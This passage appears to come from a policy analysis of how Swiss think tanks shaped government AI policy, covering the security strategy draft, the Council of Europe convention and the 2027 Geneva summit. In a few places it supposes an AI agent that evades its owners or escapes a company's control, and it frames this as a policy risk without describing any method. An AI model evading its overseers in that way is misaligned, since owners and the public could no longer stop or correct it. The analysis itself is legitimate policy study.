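The ministry treated control mainly as a legal problem. A farmer who is refused a subsidy can challenge the decision because the authority has to give its reasons. If an AI system decides, a court can check the result but may be unable to reconstruct the reasoning. The ministry says this opacity creates fears that machines are "eroding the sphere of human control". This is a serious problem for the rule of law. A government can solve it by requiring a human official to decide, but that would not help against an AI agent that evades its owners.

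According to the Federal Council's *Switzerland to contribute to global rules on artificial intelligence* (2022), the government decided after reading the report to consult legal and technical experts more often, represent Swiss positions on AI coherently abroad, and work more closely with the standards organisations in Geneva. The ministry had also proposed a mandate to negotiate an AI treaty in the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg. A Swiss official, Thomas Schneider, chaired the negotiations, which produced a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in 2024. Switzerland has signed the convention.

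The convention is probably the most important international agreement on AI that Switzerland has helped to write. CSS, GCSP and foraus have written little about its subject, and it does not cover national defence, the field CSS and GCSP know best.

### AI in the security strategy

The government's main security document is now the Security Policy Strategy 2026. The State Secretariat for Security Policy (SEPOS), part of the defence ministry, prepared it. The draft, SEPOS's *The Security Policy Strategy of Switzerland 2026* (2025), went out for consultation on 12 December 2025. The government approved the final version on 18 September 2026, with 46 measures, up from 45 in the draft, according to the Federal Council's *Comprehensive approach to security* (2026). That announcement does not mention AI. It gives priority to hybrid attacks (such as sabotage and disinformation), attacks from a distance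 and organised crime.

The draft calls AI a key technology of modern armed forces. The table compares its passage on new technologies with the two earlier reports.

| AI as | VBS, 2019 | FDFA, 2022 | SEPOS, 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon | Weapons that find, select and attack targets almost independently | Weapons that select or attack targets without direct human intervention | "increasingly autonomous weapons systems" |
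| A cyber threat | Faster and more precise attacks, but also better detection | Not discussed | "effective, automated cyberattacks" |
| A source of disinformation | Tailored propaganda and faked videos | Manipulation of "individuals or entire populations" | Disinformation that is easier to create and target |
| A system that escapes control | Weapons beyond human control, and infrastructure that staff no longer understand | Official decisions that nobody can properly review | Not mentioned in this passage |

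The draft's description of AI weapons and cyberattacks is sound, but it was hardly new by December 2025, because officials had already named both dangers in 2019. They had also listed the loss of control over international escalation as a question to investigate, and the draft's passage does not cover it.

Jean-Marc Rickli's main argument, that software could endanger strategic stability by finding hidden missiles or giving a false warning, is also missing from SEPOS. SEPOS does warn that new technologies endanger strategic stability, but it gives legal reasons, namely that it is partly unclear how international law applies to them and that some governments prevent new rules. Elsewhere the draft says that the risk of nuclear escalation is more acute than it has been for decades and that the use of nuclear weapons would have catastrophic consequences for the world, but it does not mention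 AI there.

None of the titles of the draft's 45 measures mentions AI either. This is partly sensible, because better cybersecurity helps a water company survive a cyberattack whether a person or an AI agent carries it out. But many security measures assume an opponent with a purpose. Switzerland can threaten a hostile government with sanctions or imprison a criminal, whereas an escaped agent may have no owner who wanted the attack. The authorities would then need to know which company could stop the agent and how to reach that company at night.

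Several measures resemble Fischer's advice from 2018. They concern export controls, the screening of foreign investment and "knowledge security", which means protecting sensitive research from unwanted transfer. Fischer was early and may well have been right, but there is no evidence that her advice led to the measures. Other countries introduced similar rules in the meantime, a trend that SEPOS itself describes.

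The same caution applies to the Federal Intelligence Service (FIS), whose *Switzerland Security 2025* calls the rivalry between the United States and China the dominant strategic trend and counts the "battle for technological supremacy" as one aspect of it. Fischer had described that battle seven years earlier, but so had many think tanks in Washington. The government's arms control strategy for 2022 to 2025 treats autonomous weapons as a separate field of action, and the FDFA refers to the strategy in connection with the CCW talks. Switzerland's later positions in those talks are close to GCSP's, but Swiss diplomats already knew the subject from years of working on it.

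More recent official texts take a similar position. The national cyber strategy has over 90 projects under way and new measures on AI in cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *Switzerland advances National Cyberstrategy implementation*. An article in the government's voice on Swissinfo warns that AI lets more actors spread sophisticated disinformation with little effort. FDFA's *Security policy* (August 2026) describes rapid technological development as an additional challenge and presents multilateral dialogue, arms control and international law as a neutral state's response. GCSP would agree, but Switzerland was recommending dialogue and arms control long before anyone at GCSP wrote about AI, so this overlap is not evidence of GCSP's influence.

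### Advice that leaves no footnotes

Researchers also influence governments by talking to them. Rickli sits on a board that advises the head of the Swiss army on digitalisation, so he can raise his concerns with the people who decide what the army buys. His seat shows that the army values his advice, but to show that the army has followed it, one would need to link a decision, such as a new rule on testing AI, to what he told the board.

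The state also has its own specialists. In early 2019 the defence procurement office set up the Cyber-Defence Campus, which links the ministry with universities and companies and runs research projects on machine learning. *Machine Learning for Intelligence* (Voutaz 2026), an article in the army's journal, discusses the benefits and risks of such methods for intelligence services. Voutaz, a mathematician affiliated with the campus, works on techniques for detecting early signs of riots, wars and revolutions. An officer who wants to know whether a program can recognise malware will ask a specialist of this kind, and will turn to CSS or GCSP for the politics. This division of labour may explain why the two centres appear so rarely in official texts about AI.

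CSS still writes for these readers, and two of its Policy Briefs from 2026 are close to their daily work. In No. 7, Daniel Möckli proposes four areas of action for a more coherent foreign and security policy. No. 8, by Lucas Renaud, covers trends in intelligence, including technology. Neither has AI in its title. The strategy the government approved in September will guide officials for several years, and they have to report on its progress by the end of 2028. That report would be a good place to look for the influence of either brief.

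### The Geneva summit of 2027

Switzerland will have a much larger audience in June 2027, when Geneva hosts the next global AI summit. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, and South Korea, France and India followed. In July 2025, a senior Swiss diplomat confirmed the country's interest in hosting in a speech he read for the economics minister, Guy Parmelin. The Federal Council had reaffirmed that interest two weeks earlier, according to Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2025).

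At Bletchley, Switzerland endorsed a stronger warning about AI than any in its own security strategy. The declaration, which the United States and China also supported, recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or not. It named misuse and unintended problems of control among the causes. Later summits gave more room to investment, innovation and access for poorer countries, and their names changed to match, from Britain's "safety" summit to France's "action" summit and India's "impact" summit.

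The speech of July 2025 suggests that Switzerland will continue in this direction without dropping safety. It welcomed the first *International AI Safety Report* as a step towards shared evidence about risks and safeguards. But most of it concerned inclusion, human rights and opportunity, and it described Geneva as a future "technology deployment hub" for developing practical tools for international cooperation. It did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. Parmelin's text praised ICAIN and the two federal universities, but not CSS, GCSP or foraus.

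The speech is weak evidence about the summit's agenda, because a diplomat opening a conference called AI for Good was unlikely to dwell on disaster. As host, Switzerland can propose subjects, and GCSP has two specific ideas to offer: its nuclear experts' warning channel and the compact's incident exchange. Governments could try either one without a treaty or agreement on when superintelligence might arrive. Anyone could also trace both ideas to documents that GCSP had published or promoted, which is not true of most ideas in Swiss AI policy. However, the summits have largely left military AI to the REAIM meetings, so a channel set up in Geneva might cover an AI agent that escaped a company's control but not a faulty program in a nuclear warning centre.
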